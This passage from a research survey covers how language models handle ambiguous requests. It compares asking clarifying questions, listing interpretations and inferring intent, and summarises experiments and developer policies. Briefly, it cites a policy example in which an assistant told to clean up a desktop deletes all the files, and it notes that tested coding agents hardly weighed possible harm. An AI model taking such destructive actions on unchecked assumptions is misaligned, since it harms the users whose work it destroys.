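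Information gain also differs from usefulness. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the improvement it allows in the final result:

$$V(q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Big[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)\mid \text{answer}]\Big]-\max_y\mathbb{E}[U(y)].$$

Here $U(y)$ is the user's satisfaction with result $y$. In their example, the user requests a picture of a family at breakfast. If the picture is meant to advertise furniture, asking about the table is worth more than asking about the food, even if the two answers are equally hard to predict.

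The sorting rules show the same difference. If the four rules are equally likely and the model may ask only one question, a question that splits the rules evenly and one that splits them unevenly are equally valuable, because each raises expected accuracy from 75 to 87.5 percent. With a second question, expected accuracy reaches 100 percent after the even split and 94 percent after the uneven one. For a user who will submit only bears in museums, a question about hikers yields a full bit of information but doesn't improve accuracy.

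### Twenty questions and code

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested their method on an animal guessing game. One model asked ten yes-or-no questions, and another answered them. The first model then ranked ten candidate animals, scoring 10 if the right one came first and 0 if it was missing. The table shows average scores for four ways of choosing questions.

| Model | Ask the first question that comes up | Model picks from five | Most even split | Split weighted by the model's own probabilities |
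|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |

The even split, which treats all sampled animals as equally likely, did best with every model. Weighting the animals by the model's own probabilities did worst with two of the three models. A model's prior can make its questions worse as well as its answers, presumably because the model uses its questions on animals it already rates as likely.

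The second test used programming problems with incomplete descriptions. One problem is to write a function that removes all elements occurring more than once from a list. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the function could return 4, 3, 5 or just 3. To answer a question, the user either confirms or rejects a proposed test case, or supplies the output for a given input. The second kind of question is a request for the label of an example, ideally a separating one. In the experiment, a correct program answered in place of a user. The table shows the share of generated programs that passed hidden tests.

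| Problems and model | No questions | Four test cases, unselected | Four test cases, even split | Four inputs, unselected | Four inputs, even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | 46% | 71% | 86% | 76% | 85% |
| HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | 71% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 84% |
| APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | 32% | 62% | 71% | 70% | 77% |
| APPS, GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 63% | 75% | 75% | 87% |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selecting questions helps less when the model is more capable. This holds on HumanEval but not on the harder APPS problems, where the stronger model gained more. Some of the improvement over asking no questions has little to do with ambiguity, because extra test cases also expose programs that are wrong under any interpretation of the task.

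The method depends on which solutions are sampled. If all twenty follow the animal rule, every question about the rule scores zero, so the model has no reason to ask one. Kobalczyk and colleagues reduce this risk by requesting a "diverse and representative" sample. Their method also does not specify whether to ask at all or when to stop.

### Training models to list the readings

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to give up to five interpretations of a request in one reply, each with its own answer. One request in their data is to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers, and each interpretation needs a different database query.

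The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to earn more reward. For ambiguous requests, the reward was the share of valid answers that the reply covered. For clear requests, it was the share of answers in the reply that were right, which discouraged needless alternatives. The training data had to contain the valid answers, but didn't need written interpretations or clarifying questions.

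The table shows how often a reply covered every valid answer to an ambiguous request. Both Qwen3 models in the first two columns were told to look for different readings of the request.

| Test | Qwen3 4B, instructed | Qwen3 235B, instructed | Qwen3 4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries (Ambrosia) | 4% | 18% | 74% |
| Questions about a passage (Abg-CoQA) | 46% | 46% | 61% |

The training carried over to some extent to AmbiQT, a set of database questions not used in training. The trained model covered every valid answer 49 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a version trained to imitate sample replies.

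The trained model was less successful at giving clear questions a single answer. On clear questions about a passage, only 41 percent of the answers it listed were right, the same as before training. The list usually included the right answer, but also others that the user did not need. Saparina and Lapata consider this preferable to silently choosing a wrong reading where safety is at stake. For everyday questions, the extra answers could soon become tiresome.

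They also report that drawing several separate replies from a model did not recover the different readings, but having the model list them in a single reply worked better. Methods that look for ambiguity in independent samples may therefore miss it.

On the passage questions, the trained model's answers were closer to the correct ones than those of ACT, a system trained to ask for clarification (similarity scores of 83.0 and 75.1). But ACT used a different underlying model, so the comparison does not show that listing is better than asking. Listing also works only for answers, such as where to put a bucket, and not for actions, since an agent cannot both delete the old files and keep them.

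### Training models to ask

Pranav M R and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to ask questions of users who may lose patience. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own. Its reward was the share of hidden details that its description included.

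The untrained model recovered 28 percent of the hidden details and the trained model 78 percent when the number of questions equaled the number of hidden details. Without questions, the untrained model recovered 15 percent and the trained model 14 percent. The training therefore made the model better at asking questions but not at guessing what users leave out.

The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who stopped answering at an unpredictable point, expecting it to learn to ask the most valuable questions first. But when the test users were impatient too, this version recovered 66 percent of the details, compared with 69 percent for the one trained on patient users. Both versions did worse when they could decide when to stop, because they tended to stop too early.

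In a study of 76 people, each described a photograph, answered questions for as long as they liked, and then received a generated image. The trained model in this study was the version trained with patient users.

| Average per image | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words exchanged | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

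Participants got closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, though each question took more reading and writing. Both gains in similarity are small on a scale that runs up to 1. Nobody measured whether participants were happier with the images.

The participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted, which real users often don't. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive systems, distinguishes three reasons why a request may leave something unspecified. The user may be content with any reasonable choice, may have a preference but not have stated it, or may not have formed one yet. Asking a question is unnecessary in the first case and most useful in the second. In the third, the user may need to see some alternatives before they can answer.

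### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent that reports low confidence may be unsure what the user wants or unsure how to get it, and only the first kind of doubt calls for a question to the user. An agent asked to buy "a shirt" may not know which colour the user wants. If the request is for a black leather jacket, the agent may know exactly what to look for and still face dozens of similar products.

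Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, uses a prompt, with no training, to separate an agent's uncertainty about the request from its confidence in an action. Before each action, the agent rates from 0 to 1 how much the request leaves open. If the rating is 0.5 or more, it must ask for clarification. It rates its confidence in the action separately.

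Matsnev tested this with five models on shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half the requests. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were warranted with the share of incomplete requests that led to a question.

| Method | Household tasks | Shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence rating | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One rating, with earlier ratings kept in view | 0.50 | 0.21 |
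| Separate ratings | 0.68 | 0.46 |

Separate ratings clearly improved on the other methods, but an agent that asked every time would score about 0.67, since half of the requests were incomplete. On household tasks, separate ratings distinguished complete requests from incomplete ones and led to the right decision in about 68 percent of runs. On shopping tasks, they led to the right decision in 49 percent of runs, no better than chance.

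The extra ratings may also distract the agent from its work. Across five benchmarks, average task success was 28.6 percent with one rating and 27.0 percent with separate ones. Matsnev attributes this to the agent splitting limited reasoning between the task and the ratings, and recommends training models to make the distinction instead. In one result Matsnev cites, training raised a small model's accuracy at clarification from 36.5 to 65.2 percent.

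### Whether to infer or to ask

Researchers disagree about which ability matters more. Some want models to fill gaps as most users would want, using the instructions, the context and their training. Kobalczyk and colleagues associate this view with Tamkin and colleagues, and with training on human preferences in general. Its main attraction is that it requires no extra effort from the user. People leave out details because they expect a competent helper to supply them, and answering a question about each one would take longer than doing the job themselves. Needless questions may also leave a user with too little patience for an important one.

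Kobalczyk and colleagues disagree. Training on many people's preferences moves a model towards the average user, who may differ from the person sending the request. Better training can make the model reliably right for the majority, but not for someone who means a different task by the same prompt. The errors also fall repeatedly on the same people, those with unusual habits. Kobalczyk and colleagues worry most about areas such as medicine, where one wrong guess can do serious harm. AM-Bench's estimates, though optimistic, also suggest that agents lose a good deal by not asking about missing goals.

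Much of this disagreement comes from considering different cases. Under the formula above, inferring the task is better when $p$ is high, mistakes would do little harm, and the user's answer to a question would be used only once. Asking is better when mistakes would do serious harm or the answer will settle many later decisions. An assistant should therefore be more willing to infer when a writer requests a poem about rain than when an employee lets it move thirty colleagues' files.

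How far to trust the model's own estimate of $p$ remains in dispute. The case for inference is strongest if models can tell when a user is likely to be an exception. In the guessing game, questions chosen with the models' own probabilities did worse than questions that ignored them, which gives some reason for doubt. But those models are now old, and a current assistant may know much more about a user from earlier conversations.

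### What developers want their models to do

Developers' published policies combine inference with asking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, lists a guideline from an early version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The guideline was to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) adds an example in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask "as appropriate".

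The October 2026 revision puts more weight on understanding the user. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models should go beyond specific instructions and use good judgement in situations those instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's view of what people want. Such context can shrink the identified set without the model having to ask a question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the revision probably changes the emphasis rather than discouraging models from asking.

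Anthropic uses a comparable document, a constitution, in training. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) says the constitution explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them, which could help a model in cases that no rule covers. It also says the model's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

A phrase like "as appropriate" leaves the hardest part of the decision to the model, which has to judge how likely and how harmful a mistake would be. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested hardly took the possible harm into account.
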